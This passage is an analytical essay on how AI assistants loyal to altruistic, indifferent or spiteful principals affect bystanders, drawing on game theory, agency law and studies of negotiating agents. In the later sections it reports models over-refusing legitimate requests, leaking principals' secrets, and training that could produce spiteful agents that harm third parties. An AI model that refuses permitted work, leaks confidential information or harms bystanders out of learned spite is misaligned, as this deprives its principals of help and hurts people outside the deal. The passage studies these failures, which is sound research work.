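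At α = 0.05, Ana would sue if Ben didn't repay her. Ben knows this, so he would repay, and she can safely lend. At α = 0.15, she wouldn't sue, because his loss would matter more to her than her own gain, so Ben would keep the money. She doesn't care enough about him to give it away, so she never makes the loan, and both miss a deal they would have made if she cared less. Above an α of about 0.17, she would lend even if she expected no repayment. So her goodwill does harm only when α is between about 0.11 and 0.17.

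An assistant could rescue the deal if Ana authorised it in advance to collect the debt. It would do better to find a form of security that costs Ben less than a lawsuit, such as holding some of his café equipment until he pays. According to ProMarket, Buchanan thought that people who violate property rights in general have nothing to fear when enforcing the right costs the owner more than the violation does. AI could make enforcement very cheap, which would deter people who take advantage of their neighbours' patience. But cheap enforcement would also make it easy to pursue a poor debtor over a trivial sum that most people would let go.

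### What firmness costs

Commitment fails worst when Ben isn't exploiting anyone. Suppose he breaks his leg and can't work. An assistant bound to give exactly 13.3 leaves him with half of what Ana would want him to have. The advance gift of 17 leaves him better off because the assistant can still top him up to 26.7. If Ben is healthy, he still prefers to work.

A mistaken forecast can do similar damage. If Ana puts the effort of Ben's café work at 0.3 and it is really 0.6, a fixed gift of 17 will keep him working. After allowing for the effort, his 37 is then worth only 20.3 to him, a little better than the 17 he would get by resting. If the assistant were free to give him more, he would quit and have 26.7, and resting is the better use of his time in this case. A fixed gift could also leave Ana poorer than Ben if she lost most of her money.

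Exceptions for illness or bad luck would help, but they may give Ben a reason to exaggerate his troubles and the assistant a reason to pry into them. So it makes sense for Ana to start with arrangements that need no refusals, such as an adequate gift in advance. She should save binding refusals for cases where the exploitation is expensive and the assistant can recognise real misfortune.

### Signs of exploitation

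No single piece of behaviour proves that Ben is exploiting Ana. People often work a little less when they have more money, and a gift that lets a tired man close his café on Mondays may be doing exactly what it should. The signs to look for are changes that make sense only because of how the assistant calculates its gifts:

- Ben's income or savings fall shortly before each decision about gifts and recover soon afterwards.
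- He turns down work or investments that similar neighbours without a generous friend accept.
- He makes his need hard to reverse, for example by selling his ovens just before asking for help.
- Someone else who profits from the gifts presses Ana to continue them. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a government that avoids the conditions on its aid by giving a contract to a company, which then lobbies the donor to keep paying.

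If Ben asks his own assistant how to get the most out of the year, it could advise him to close the café and wait for Ana's help, even if he would never have thought of taking advantage of her. Exploitation that is rare among neighbours could then become common once they have assistants. This is a guess, but an assessor could test it by giving a simulated Ben a capable assistant and a description of Ana's rule for making gifts.

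With the real Ben, the assistant can fix the amount of his gift for a year and tell him so in advance. If he goes back to work and starts saving again, he was probably responding to the old rule. If nothing changes, he may be ill, or the café may be failing, and Ana should hear about that before she decides to be stricter.

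## Count the other principals and the people no one cares about

An assistant that serves one altruist wastes nothing she values, but this can change once a second altruist helps the same person. Suppose another neighbour, Cy, is as fond of Ben as Ana is. Ana and Cy have 80 each, and Ben has 20. Each donor has an α of 0.5 for Ben and no concern for the other.

Ana stops giving when Ben has half as much as she has left, and so does Cy. If each gives g, they stop when

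20 + 2g = ½(80 − g),

so g is 8 and Ben ends up with 36. Ana alone would have given him 13.3 and left him with 33.3. The second donor has as much money and goodwill as the first, but leaves Ben only 2.7 better off because Ana cuts her own gift. More donors would hardly help. Nobody with 80 gives to a man who already has 40, so Ben can't get past 40 this way however many such friends he has.

Ana and Cy could instead agree to give equal amounts. Ben then receives 2 units for each unit Ana gives, so she wants to keep giving until each donor has given 20 and all three people have 60. Both donors prefer this, since their overall utility is 6.14, compared with 6.07 when they give separately. Ben's welfare is a public good to them, and each would like the other to give.

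| What the donors do | Ana | Cy | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives separately | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| Both keep an agreement to give 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cy gives 20 and Ana then does as she likes | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Cy binds himself to give nothing | 66.7 | 80 | 33.3 |

Loyalty doesn't solve this. If Cy's assistant pays its 20 first, Ben has 40, and Ana's assistant correctly works out that she no longer wants to give him anything. The better it follows her preferences, the more reliably it breaks an agreement that nobody can enforce.

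A binding promise from even one donor can fix the problem. If Cy's assistant commits to match Ana's gifts one for one, she gives 20 and so does he. But such promises can also hurt Ben. Cy would rather bind himself to give nothing and leave all the giving to Ana than have both give separately. If both donors did this at the same time, Ben would have only his own 20. So an assessor should ask whether the assistants can make binding agreements with each other, as well as whether each can bind itself alone.

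### When separate giving works

Surprisingly, separate giving can protect one giver from being cheated by another. Suppose Ana's assistant tricks Cy out of 5. She now has 85 and gives 13, while he has 75 and gives 3. The final amounts are still 72, 72 and 36, so she gains nothing by the trick, even though she doesn't care about Cy. *Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods* (Cremer and Roeder, 2014) attributes to Warr the general result that moving money between people who all contribute to the same public good changes nothing, as long as they all keep contributing and are equally good at providing it. In this example, the protection ends once Cy has lost 8, because he then stops giving.

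Cremer and Roeder's own result is more hopeful. They extend the rotten kid mechanism to two families linked by a marriage. Each spouse is selfish and has an altruistic parent who counts the child's utility equally with their own. The spouses first decide how much time to spend on housework, which benefits them both, and how much to spend with their own parents. Each parent then decides how much to leave their child. The couple does the efficient amount of housework without any agreement, and all four people consume the same amount, even if one parent started richer.

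This works because the parents adjust their bequests. If a spouse gives up 10 in wages to do housework, that spouse's parent adds 5 to the bequest, so the spouse bears only half of the loss. The spouse also gets only half of the couple's benefit from the housework. Since the loss and the benefit are both halved, each spouse does as much housework as the couple as a whole would want.

The result requires that the spouses earn equal wages, that both parents leave a bequest, and that the gap between the parents' wealth is smaller than the wages the richer parent's child would give up by doing all the housework. When the gap is larger, that child does all the housework, and does too much of it, because the poorer spouse values the last hour at less than half the wages it costs. If wages differ, efficiency requires the lower earner to do all the housework, but in one of Cremer and Roeder's examples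 the higher earner does it all. That spouse earns twice as much per hour but also has a parent with wealth of 20, while the other's parent has 3. Cremer and Roeder point out that when wages are close, the outcome is close to efficient.

The result also depends on the parents counting their children equally with themselves. At Ana's α of 0.5, each spouse would bear only a third of the lost wages and still get half the benefit, so by the same reasoning the couple would do too much housework.

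None of this helps Ben, because in the model each parent supports a different person, and the bequests encourage those two people to contribute to something they share. But Ana and Cy support the same person, and nobody pays Ana back when she gives him more.

### When a little concern makes things worse

Ana and Cy's gifts fall short of what both want, but Ben is still better off than if they were selfish. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), an essay by Corts, argues that altruism can have worse results than selfishness. Using a simple game, Corts shows that altruists may face coordination problems that selfish people don't have. Even without such problems, people who care about each other, but less than about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish people.

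Two games with invented payoffs show how each can happen. In the first, Ana and Cy are neighbours who each own half the parts for a shed. If both keep their parts, each gets 3. If one gives their parts to the other, the receiver builds a good shed and gets 7, and the giver gets 0. If both give, some parts break in the post and each gets 2. If both are selfish, they keep their parts, for a total of 6. If each values the other's payoff as much as their own, both prefer that exactly one of them gives, for a total of 7. But unless they agree on who gives, both may give, for a total of only 4.

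In the other game, Ana and Cy share a well. Ana decides whether to lend Cy her pump, and Cy decides how heavily to water his garden.

| | Cy waters lightly | Cy waters heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her pump | Ana 10, Cy 4 | Ana 4, Cy 3 |
| Ana lends her pump | Ana 9, Cy 7 | Ana 1, Cy 12 |

If both are selfish, Ana keeps the pump whatever Cy does. He then waters lightly, since heavy watering by hand isn't worth the effort, and their total payoff is 14. If each instead gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own, Ana lends the pump whatever Cy does. With the pump, heavy watering raises his payoff by 5 and lowers hers by 8, which he counts as 4, so he waters heavily. The total falls to 13. If each gave the other's payoff the same weight as their own, Ana would lend the pump, Cy would water lightly, and the total would be 16.

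So Ana's concern for Cy leads her to lend the pump, but his concern for her is too weak to stop him from watering heavily. She ends up with 1 instead of 10, and even after counting his gain at half weight, she would have preferred that both were selfish. This result depends on the two choosing independently. If Ana's assistant moved first and foresaw the heavy watering, it would keep the pump. It would do better still to lend the pump on condition that Cy waters lightly, an outcome both prefer to the selfish one.

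*Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. Altruism reliably raises the social payoff, and spite reliably lowers it, only when each person's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. So an assessor can't assume that raising every principal's α a little would make everyone safer.

### People who serve only each other

The problem might be that Ana and Cy still count their own interests. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) studies people who don't. In an ordinary equilibrium, nobody can do better for themselves by acting differently. The paper instead uses Berge equilibrium, where nobody's companions can do better for that person by acting differently.

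This solves the pesticide game. If both farmers use the gentler method, each is already doing the best he can for the other, who gets 3 and would get 1 if he sprayed instead. If both spray, Bala could raise Anil's payoff from 2 to 4 by stopping, so that isn't a Berge equilibrium.

But Savva and colleagues ask what happens when such people need rules for making decisions together. A planner chooses a procedure without knowing what people want. The procedure succeeds if, whatever people's preferences are, its equilibria produce exactly the outcomes the planner considers acceptable. The planner must also avoid any outcome if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. The main theorem is that if people may rank the options in any strict order, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite.

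An example adapted from the paper shows where the trouble comes from. Ana, Ben and Cy are choosing where to hold a party.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Beach | Hall |
| Ben | Park | Hall | Beach |
| Cy | Hall | Beach | Park |

Suppose the planner accepts either Ben's or Cy's favourite, so the park and the hall are both acceptable. Self-interested people can carry out this rule by having Ana name Ben or Cy and letting that person choose.

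If people serve only each other, no procedure works. A working procedure would need one equilibrium that leads to the hall and another that leads to the park. In the first, the others must be unable to get Ana anything better than the hall once she has played her part. The hall is her last choice, so her part alone must guarantee it. Likewise, the park is Cy's last choice, so his part in the second equilibrium alone must guarantee the park. But Ana could play her part from the first equilibrium while Cy plays his from the second, and the party can't be in both places.

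Savva and colleagues also prove that selfish people can run every rule these altruists can, and some that the altruists can't. They call this difference an "altruism tax", and it disappears when there are only two people. The dictatorship result does not hold in some restricted settings, such as matching people into couples when everyone regards staying single as the worst outcome.

The theorem has little bearing on someone like Ana, who cares about both herself and Ben and picks the action she likes best. The people in the theorem are altruistic because they ignore their own interests when they act, whatever their preferences are. The research that Savva and colleagues cite on ordinary altruists is mostly favourable. In Kucuksenel's 2012 model, for example, more altruism tends to bring spending on public goods closer to the efficient level. The theorem is better read as a warning against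 an extreme design in which each assistant ignores its own principal and works only for the other principals.

### Loyal assistants that fail together

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyzes the problem from the side of the AIs. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose routes for their passengers, and both lose time if they pick the same road. The outcome depends on four things, each measured on a scale where 1 is the best score.

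| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| Individual capability | How much of the utility within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium, towards the highest total they could reach |

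Collective capability includes anything that helps agents work together, such as communication, norms, institutions and commitments. Ana's and Cy's assistants may score 1 on both individual measures and still leave Ben with 36, because they can't bind themselves to an agreement.

Much larger losses are possible. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can face a game with only one equilibrium, in which their principals lose almost everything at stake. For example, suppose each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other gets 100. Each agent does better for its own principal by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other agent does, so both principals get 1 instead of 99.

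The authors' main theorem puts a limit on such losses. If w* is the highest average welfare the agents could reach, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium between fully capable agents, and CC is their collective capability, then roughly

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r[mistakes + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + remainder.

The first term shrinks to zero as each agent's preferences approach its principal's. The term for mistakes is the welfare that agents lose by responding badly to each other, and r converts the agents' utility scale into the principals'. The remainder disappears if the same conversion works for every agent and its principal, or if all the agents want the same thing. If individual alignment and capability are perfect and the scales match, only (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) is left. In the example, w* − w₀ is 98, so agents that can't cooperate at all may lose all 98, and agents with a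 collective capability of 0.5 can lose at most 49.

Perfect scores on alignment with principals and on both kinds of capability guarantee an efficient outcome, but not the highest total for the principals. For example, if Ana's assistant expresses her wishes on a larger scale than Cy's assistant uses for his, assistants that together maximise the sum of the two will favour Ana.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their four measures on randomly generated games and found that the principals' welfare rose with each. In small games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy when there are few options. Capability was much harder to estimate from limited observations than alignment, because watching agents only together, or only alone, doesn't show how well they would do in the other setting. An assessor who has tested Ana's assistant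 only by itself therefore knows little about what it will do when it interacts with Cy's.

This theorem covers only the principals' welfare. Ben's welfare counts only because Ana and Cy care about him, so the welfare of someone they don't care about doesn't count at all. Better cooperation between assistants can make that person poorer. Suppose a stranger named Dora sells vegetables, and Ana's and Cy's assistants are both trying to buy her crop. If they bid against each other, she gets 10, but if they are good at cooperating, they agree to bid 6 and share the savings. Their collective capability is then higher and their principals are better off, but Dora gets 4 less.

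### Loving some people and ignoring others

Dora is worse off if Ana loves someone else. Suppose Dora also has 20, and Ana's α is 0.5 for Ben and 0.01 for Dora. After Ana's gift to Ben, another unit for herself or Ben is worth 0.015 to her, while a unit for Dora is worth 0.01/20, or 0.0005. So Ana's assistant will accept a project that costs Dora up to 30 units for each unit it brings Ben, as long as the amounts are small.

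If Ana cared nothing for Ben, she would keep her 80, another unit would be worth only 0.0125 to her, and the limit would be 25. Her love for Ben makes her a little harder on Dora, because supporting him leaves her with less money and makes each unit matter more to her. When the assistant profits at Dora's expense, Ben gets a share through Ana's gift to him, so he has no reason to object.

Two kind principals can also end up in conflict if they want to help different people. Suppose Ana wants Ben to have the one free market stall, and Cy wants Dora to have it. Each principal values success at 6, and each one's assistant can spend 2 on lobbying the council. If only one side lobbies, the council gives that side the stall. Otherwise it tosses a coin. If neither lobbies, each principal has an even chance, worth 3. But lobbying alone is worth 4, and if the other side lobbies, lobbying too is worth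 1 while staying out is worth 0. Both assistants therefore lobby, and each principal spends 2 without improving on the even chance they would have had anyway.

Dora may get nothing even if many people care about her a little. Suppose a thousand principals have 80 units each, and each has an α of 0.01 for her. Each values a unit in her hands at 0.0005 and a unit of their own at 0.0125, so none of them gives her anything. Together, they value the unit in her hands at 0.5, which is 40 times the value each places on a unit of their own. All of them would favor a tax of a thousandth of a unit each to give her one unit, but a thousand loyal assistants acting separately would send her nothing.

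Among people who look as though no one cares about them, therefore, some have many principals who each care slightly, and others have none who care at all. An assessor should find out which is true of a bystander, because widespread faint concern can become real help if the assistants can make a joint agreement, or if one AI combines everyone's preferences. If every principal's weight on Dora is exactly zero, cooperation between their assistants will bring her nothing, except by accident or because she has something to sell.

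### Envy and malice

A principal may put negative weight on another person's welfare. In *On Hatred*, Klumpp and Mialon (2013) model hate as "reverse-altruism", a preference for the other person to do badly. They find that it can make a game strongly zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, even if only one player hates the other.

Suppose Ana's α for Ben is −0.2, and she has 80 and he has 20, as before. A unit is worth 0.0125 to her, and a unit lost by Ben is worth 0.2/20, or 0.01, so she would give up 0.8 to make him lose 1. If he fell to 10, she would give up as much as 1.6. His losses please her more as he gets poorer, whereas with a positive α they troubled her more and she eventually stopped. The harm therefore speeds up, and with logarithmic utility she doesn't stop until he has nothing.

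Faint malice is normally harmless because hurting people takes trouble. At an α of −0.01, Ana would give up only 0.04 for each unit Ben lost, and few people with so little malice would bother to pursue a neighbour. But a capable assistant might find a planning complaint that took 0.3 from her and 10 from him, and she would approve it. Mild malice becomes dangerous to Ben because the assistant is good at finding ways to affect him that take little from Ana, which is also why her mild goodwill was useful to him.

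Envy, unlike malice, depends on who is ahead. Suppose Ben's overall utility is his own money minus half the amount by which Ana is ahead of him. He would then spend 1 to destroy anything of hers worth more than 3, but only while she was ahead. If Ana's assistant earns her 10 without changing Ben's own life, his overall utility falls by 5. Private utility seems the better test of harm here, since counting his envy would let him veto her success.

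Ray and Vohra show that hatred need not make the outcome inefficient if people affect each other only through how well off they are. But an efficient outcome among people who hate each other may be a poor one. Suppose Ana and Cy each get 1 unit of enjoyment from an evening's reading. If each gives the other's overall utility a weight of 0.5, both end up with 2, and no other outcome is better for either. Ray and Vohra prove that whenever people feel only goodwill, a single outcome is best for everybody, and every equilibrium reaches it. If the weights are −0.5 instead, both end up with 0.67. Taking away Cy's book would raise Ana to 1.33 and lower him to −0.67, and that outcome is efficient too.

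The theorem no longer applies once an assistant can take the book away. If each assistant can spoil the other principal's evening without any loss to its own principal, it will, because that raises its own principal's overall utility. Both principals then end up with 0 instead of 0.67, so they are worse off even by their own spiteful standards. Malicious principals would gain from a truce, but like the two donors, they would need a way to enforce it.

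A sizeable minority of Andreoni and Miller's students were sometimes spiteful. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes newer experiments, such as money-burning games, in which people make others worse off at a cost to themselves. This behavior looks more like spite, envy or malice than punishment for breaking a social norm. Russell's *Human Compatible* also discusses envy and malice as a difficulty for machines that try to satisfy human preferences.

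An assistant can be spiteful even when its principal isn't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that training could select for spite if developers choose agents by how well they do relative to others in multi-agent tasks. If Ana's assistant learned to bargain in a tournament where only the ranking counted, training rewarded it as much for the other side's loss as for its own side's gain. The Center recommends that developers avoid this kind of selection and filter out human feedback that rewards spite. It acknowledges that a less spiteful AI might be easier to exploit, but doesn't think this outweighs the benefit.

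An assessor can test for spite by giving the assistant two deals that are equally good for Ana and differ only in what Ben gets. An assistant that doesn't care about him will choose either, and one that cares even slightly will choose the deal that is better for him. If it keeps choosing the deal that is worse for Ben, the assessor should check whether Ana shares that preference. If she doesn't, the spite probably came from training.

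## Decide what limits to add

How much restraint Ana's assistant needs depends partly on how hard it already works for her. Current assistants are less loyal than they could be, and in 2026 several researchers measured the shortfall and tried to correct it.

### How agents behave when they act for one side

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models on conversations in which the model acts for one person and talks to another. In one case, similar to the sale of Ana's car, a seller is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal that figure or how keen she is to sell. The buyer then asks for her lowest price. The agent fails if it tells him, gives in under pressure, or hints that she is in a hurry. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request, such as summarising the seller's own notes for her.

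Nine of the models failed in at most about 20% of cases, and three failed in 54% to 75%. Those three leaked very little and failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi tried special instructions and extra training, and found that whatever reduced leaks also increased refusals.

They call these failures "harm", but nearly all of the harm is to the principal. One of their six categories does cover leaks of other people's secrets, such as when an agent acting for one witness to an incident reveals the names of all the others. None of the categories covers how well the buyer does.

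Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a larger set of 10,298 examples and used it to train models as well as test them. When the agent writes to the other party, a second model that doesn't know the principal's secrets tries to work them out from the message. The agent's reward is

R = U − 0.5L,

where U is its progress on the principal's task and L is the share of the secrets that the second model recovers, with the more damaging ones counting for more. After this training, small models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single exchanges. Huang and colleagues assume a legitimate principal and put truthfulness and legal duties outside what loyalty can override. But R has no term for the other party, whom they call the opponent, so this training gives an agent no reason to care what happens to Ben.

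A third set of tests comes from agency law, the law about people who act for others. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) had 17 models negotiate refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales against a scripted counterparty. The best model did its duty to the principal in 75% of cases and the weakest in 6%. Of the agreements reached, 48% broke at least one duty, such as keeping the principal's limit secret or asking before accepting a doubtful offer. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain on average, but none of it when it also stated the principal's limit.

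Liu scores an agreement at 0 if it only just meets the principal's limit and at 1 if it matches the best terms a faithful agent could have reached. If Ana would accept $10,000 for the car and could have got $15,000, a sale at $12,500 scores 0.5 and a sale at $14,999 scores almost 1. But if she wanted Ben to have half the gain, the agent that ignored her wishes and sold at $14,999 would get the higher score. Liu also designed a check for false claims made to the other side but didn't use it in the results, so an agent could lie to Ben about the car's brakes and still count as faithful.

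Liu cites evidence that today's models often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have that information. This lack of skill gives Ben some protection for now, but it may disappear in the next version, so an assessor shouldn't mistake it for kindness.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a market in which both buyers and sellers had agents. In December 2025, 69 of its employees each got $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also describes parallel runs in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In different runs, the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65 and the weaker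 model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the deal the weaker one got them. So if Ben doesn't complain, the assessor learns little about whether he got a bad deal.

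Some participants asked their agents to be nice, while others told them to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the sellers' asking prices. If that is generally true, a vague request from Ana to go easy on Ben may not change what he pays, so she would do better to name the price.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they served. Taste in books is much easier to ask about than a weight of concern, so one short chat probably gives an assistant little information about Ana's α. Everyone in these two trials had an agent,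 so they don't show how someone like Ben would do if he had to bargain with an agent without one of his own.

Other researchers have tested models with the games economists use to measure altruism. Mei and colleagues, in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), found that ChatGPT chose roughly as if it were maximising the average of its own payoff and its partner's, which corresponds to an α of 1. But in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner refused to cooperate once. These models are several generations old, and they were playing for themselves. A model that gives away half of its own money in a game may still bargain hard on Ana's behalf. A more useful test would give the model a principal with a stated α and measure how much it leaves for the other side.

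### Rules written into the model

First, the developer can tell the model how to treat people it doesn't work for. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side when it negotiates for someone, but it shouldn't represent the other side's interests. The constitution compares this to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. By these rules, Claude could sell Ben the car for $14,999 as long as it didn't lie to him. It probably couldn't ruin his café for a small profit, because it is also supposed to weigh harm to third parties.

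OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), already listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals. The October 2026 version has five core values, which OpenAI introduces in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to set out to improve the world on their own. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI wrote before the October revision, explains that the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

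One change in the new version could matter to Ben. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could override. He also reports Claude Opus's assessment that this made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Still, a rule that Ana can switch off protects Ben only while she doesn't know about the harm or would rather avoid it. If she knows about the harm and is willing to cause it, he depends on the rules she can't change.

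Rules of this kind work as soon as the developer trains the model on them, and they can cover harms that Ben would never discover. But they make the assistant less useful when it applies them too cautiously, and Li and Shi's three over-refusing models show how much help a principal can lose that way. The most serious objection is that a private company writes the rules and can change them at any time. Ana can also look for a model with fewer rules if she finds them irritating, and the principals who do that are probably less kind than those who don't.

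### Law

Agency law by itself does little to protect Ben, because the duties in Liu's tests are owed to the principal. He has to rely on other law, such as fraud, nuisance and negligence. A human agent who defrauded him could be personally liable. An AI has no money and no legal personality, so he can recover his losses only from the people and companies behind it.

Liability works better when the principal has some goodwill. Suppose a project earns Ana 1 and costs Ben 2, and there is a probability p that she will have to pay him the 2. At α = 0.1, starting from 80 and 20, the expected change in her overall utility is about

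0.0125(1 − 2p) − 0.005 × 2(1 − p) = 0.0025 − 0.015p.

She turns the project down if p is above one in six. If she didn't care about Ben, she would turn it down only if p were above one half. So weak goodwill and weak courts can together prevent a harm that neither would prevent alone. This is an inference from the model, and it holds only as long as the assistant doesn't get better at hiding who caused the harm.

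*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes building agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. It calls a loyal agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Such an agent may lack the fear of prison or the conscience that can hold a human henchman back, and it may never testify against its boss. A law-following agent's refusal would protect Ben even if he never found out about the plan and could never have afforded a lawyer.

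A law-following agent has to interpret unclear laws, often from several countries, and it may refuse to do things a court would allow. A bigger weakness is that it could still outbid Ben for the stall, use a gap in his contract, or persuade the council to change the rules it has to follow. This remedy therefore needs separate limits on what assistants may do to influence officials.

It can also be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by dealings among many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. If ten assistants each raise their bids a little and Ben loses his stall, no assistant has broken a law, and their principals didn't intend his loss.

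### Property rights and payment for harm

When α was 0.1, a ban on taking kept Ben at 20, although Ana would have preferred to leave him with 9.1. The third remedy is to keep that ban in force against an assistant clever enough to get around it, and to extend the ban to side effects. Legal scholars, following Calabresi and Melamed's 1972 article, distinguish two ways to protect a right. A property rule requires Ana to get Ben's permission before she does something that harms him, while a liability rule lets her go ahead but makes her pay what a court says the harm is worth.

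Suppose Ben has a right to a quiet street. Garden parties that would earn Ana 1 and harm him by 2 don't take place under either rule, because she would have to pay him more than she would earn. Parties that would earn her 10 and harm him by 6 do take place. Ben then gets 6 under the liability rule, which leaves him where he started, while under the property rule he can ask for anything up to about 10. None of this depends on Ana's α, so giving Ben the right is the most dependable remedy when her goodwill is weak or uncertain.

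A skilled assistant might still get Ben's permission for 6.01. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when the stronger model sold to the weaker one, compared with $18.63 when the stronger model acted for both sides. Ben's rights would therefore be worth more to him if he had an equally good agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar auction among shipwrecked people who all start with the same number of clamshells to bid. If Ana and Ben bid for the market stall with money, her 80 gives her a large advantage over his 20. If they bid with equal numbers of tokens that they also need for other things, the stall goes to whoever will give up more of those things for it. But the tokens have to stay separate from money, because if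 Ana could buy Ben's tokens, her wealth would give her an advantage again.

Recording and pricing every small effect on other people takes a lot of work. Permission can also be hard to get. If fifty neighbours each have a veto over Ana's parties, any one of them can hold out for most of the profit. The most serious objection is that rights protect what people already have, so the rule does very little for someone with no savings, no café and no claim on the street.

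### Serving everyone at once

The assistant could instead serve everyone's combined welfare. If it maximized the sum of Ana's and Ben's private utilities and could move money freely, it would leave each of them with 50. Ana would lose 30 and presumably stop using the assistant. A milder version would leave their money where it is but give both people equal weight when choosing what to do. Because Ana has 80 and Ben has 20, a unit would count four times as much for Ben as for Ana. The assistant would therefore refuse a project that earned her 3 and cost him 1, unless it could also arrange for her to pay him.

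A sum can also allow a large loss to one person in exchange for small gains to many. Suppose a project gives 1 each to a hundred people who have 80, and cuts Ben from 20 to 6. The gainers' private utilities rise by 1.24 in total and his falls by 1.20, so the project raises the sum. A limit on individual losses would block this. If nobody could lose more than 1 without agreeing to it, the gainers would have to compensate Ben, and 0.14 from each of them would cover his whole loss. The limit has to apply to his total losses over time, because an assistant that makes thousands of decisions could otherwise take 0.9 from him repeatedly. But a very strict limit can let one person block something that would help everyone else enormously.

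The designers also have to decide what to add up. Suppose an AI divides 200 among Ana, Cy, Ben and Dora. Ana and Cy each give Ben's private utility a weight of 0.5. In the last row of the table, they also dislike Dora and give her private utility a weight of −0.25.

| What the AI adds up | Ana | Cy | Ben | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private utilities | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overall utilities, with two people fond of Ben | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
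| Overall utilities, with the same two also disliking Dora | 44.4 | 44.4 | 88.9 | 22.2 |

When the AI counts overall utility, Ben gets twice as much as Dora just because two people like him. Dworkin called this double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts those preferences, each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Leaving out only those takes us from the last row to the middle one, where Dora gets her 40 back but Ben still has 80. Dworkin's argument would leave out goodwill too, which gives the first row.

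If the sum leaves out a mother's wish for her child to do well, she can still give the child part of her own share, but not part of Dora's. Leaving it out is therefore less harsh than it may seem, even though the wish could be her strongest preference.

Of the four remedies, only this one helps people who have no rights to enforce and no principal who cares about them. But to apply it, someone has to measure everyone's welfare on one scale and choose how to combine the results. The strongest objection is that whoever does this gains enormous power over everyone the AI affects, including the people who thought the AI worked for them.

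### The case for loyalty

Ana tells her assistant the lowest price she would accept, what her doctor said and how much she has in the bank because she expects it to use these facts to help her. If it might use them to help anyone who would benefit more than she would, she will tell it less. That could also hurt Ben, since an assistant that knows little about Ana is less likely to learn that she would like to help him.

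Loyalty also makes it clear who is responsible. If the assistant acts for Ana and harms Ben, he knows to complain to Ana. If it acts for everyone according to a formula, Ana can say that the decision wasn't hers.

The weaker side in a negotiation often has the most need of a loyal agent. In 13 of Liu's 18 kinds of negotiation, the other party is an institution, such as an insurer, a hospital or a landlord. When Ben makes his own insurance claim, he will want an assistant that is entirely on his side, because one that split every gain evenly with a large insurer would give away money he needs more than the insurer does.

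Loyalty can still have limits, as it does for human professionals. An accountant works for the client but won't falsify the accounts, even if the client wants that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake in those roles should agree on, instead of trying to match the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. On this view, Ana's assistant may ask a high price for the car because sellers' agents may do that, but it must tell Ben about the faulty brakes whatever her α is.

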